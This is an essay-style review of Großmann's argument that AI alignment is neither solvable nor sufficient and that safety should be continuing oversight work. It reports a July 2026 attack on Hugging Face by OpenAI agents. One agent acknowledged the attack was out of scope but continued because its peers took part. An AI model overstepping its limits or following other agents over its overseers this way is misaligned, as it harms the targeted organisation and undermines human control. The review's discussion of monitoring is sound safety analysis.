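*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a more practical conclusion from the limits on guarantees, which is that AI safety should be a continuing task, like public health, rather than a problem researchers solve once before development resumes. Großmann argues that people's values conflict and change, that nobody can give general guarantees even for a fixed target, and that aligned systems could still harm society when they interact.

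The title is stronger than the argument. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that the computational results concern the worst case. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that no general guarantee is available for systems in open-ended use. A worst-case theorem is the right kind of evidence for that claim, since a general guarantee must cover rare and difficult cases too.

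Großmann also answers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough, arguing that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses, a million independent uses have a 63% chance of including at least one failure, and a hundred million would produce about a hundred. Failures may also spread from one system to another. Großmann cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. One agent's output described the attack as outside the intended scope, but gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Developers who estimate risk by testing one agent at a time could miss such failures.

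The evidence that aligned systems can cause harm together is weaker. In one study that Großmann describes, groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that none of the studies established that the individual agents were fully aligned. A clearer example involves no misbehaviour. Even if every crime record is accurate, a program can send more police to areas with more recorded crime, the police then record more crime there, and the program sends still more.

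Some researchers hope to get quantitative safety guarantees by combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that verifies whether the AI system meets the specification. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification, and both can become outdated. This is a reason to keep checking a system after release, even if it has been proved safe.

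Großmann therefore recommends monitoring how AI affects society after deployment, holding the people who deploy it responsible, and preparing institutions to respond quickly. If AI agents flood a government office with applications, for instance, the developers and the office should work together to stop it. These measures make sense whether or not alignment is solvable, so the case for them doesn't depend on the impossibility results. But they only work if people can notice a failure and recover from it. People could probably do that for an overloaded office, but in the case that worries Yudkowsky, nobody would survive to do it.
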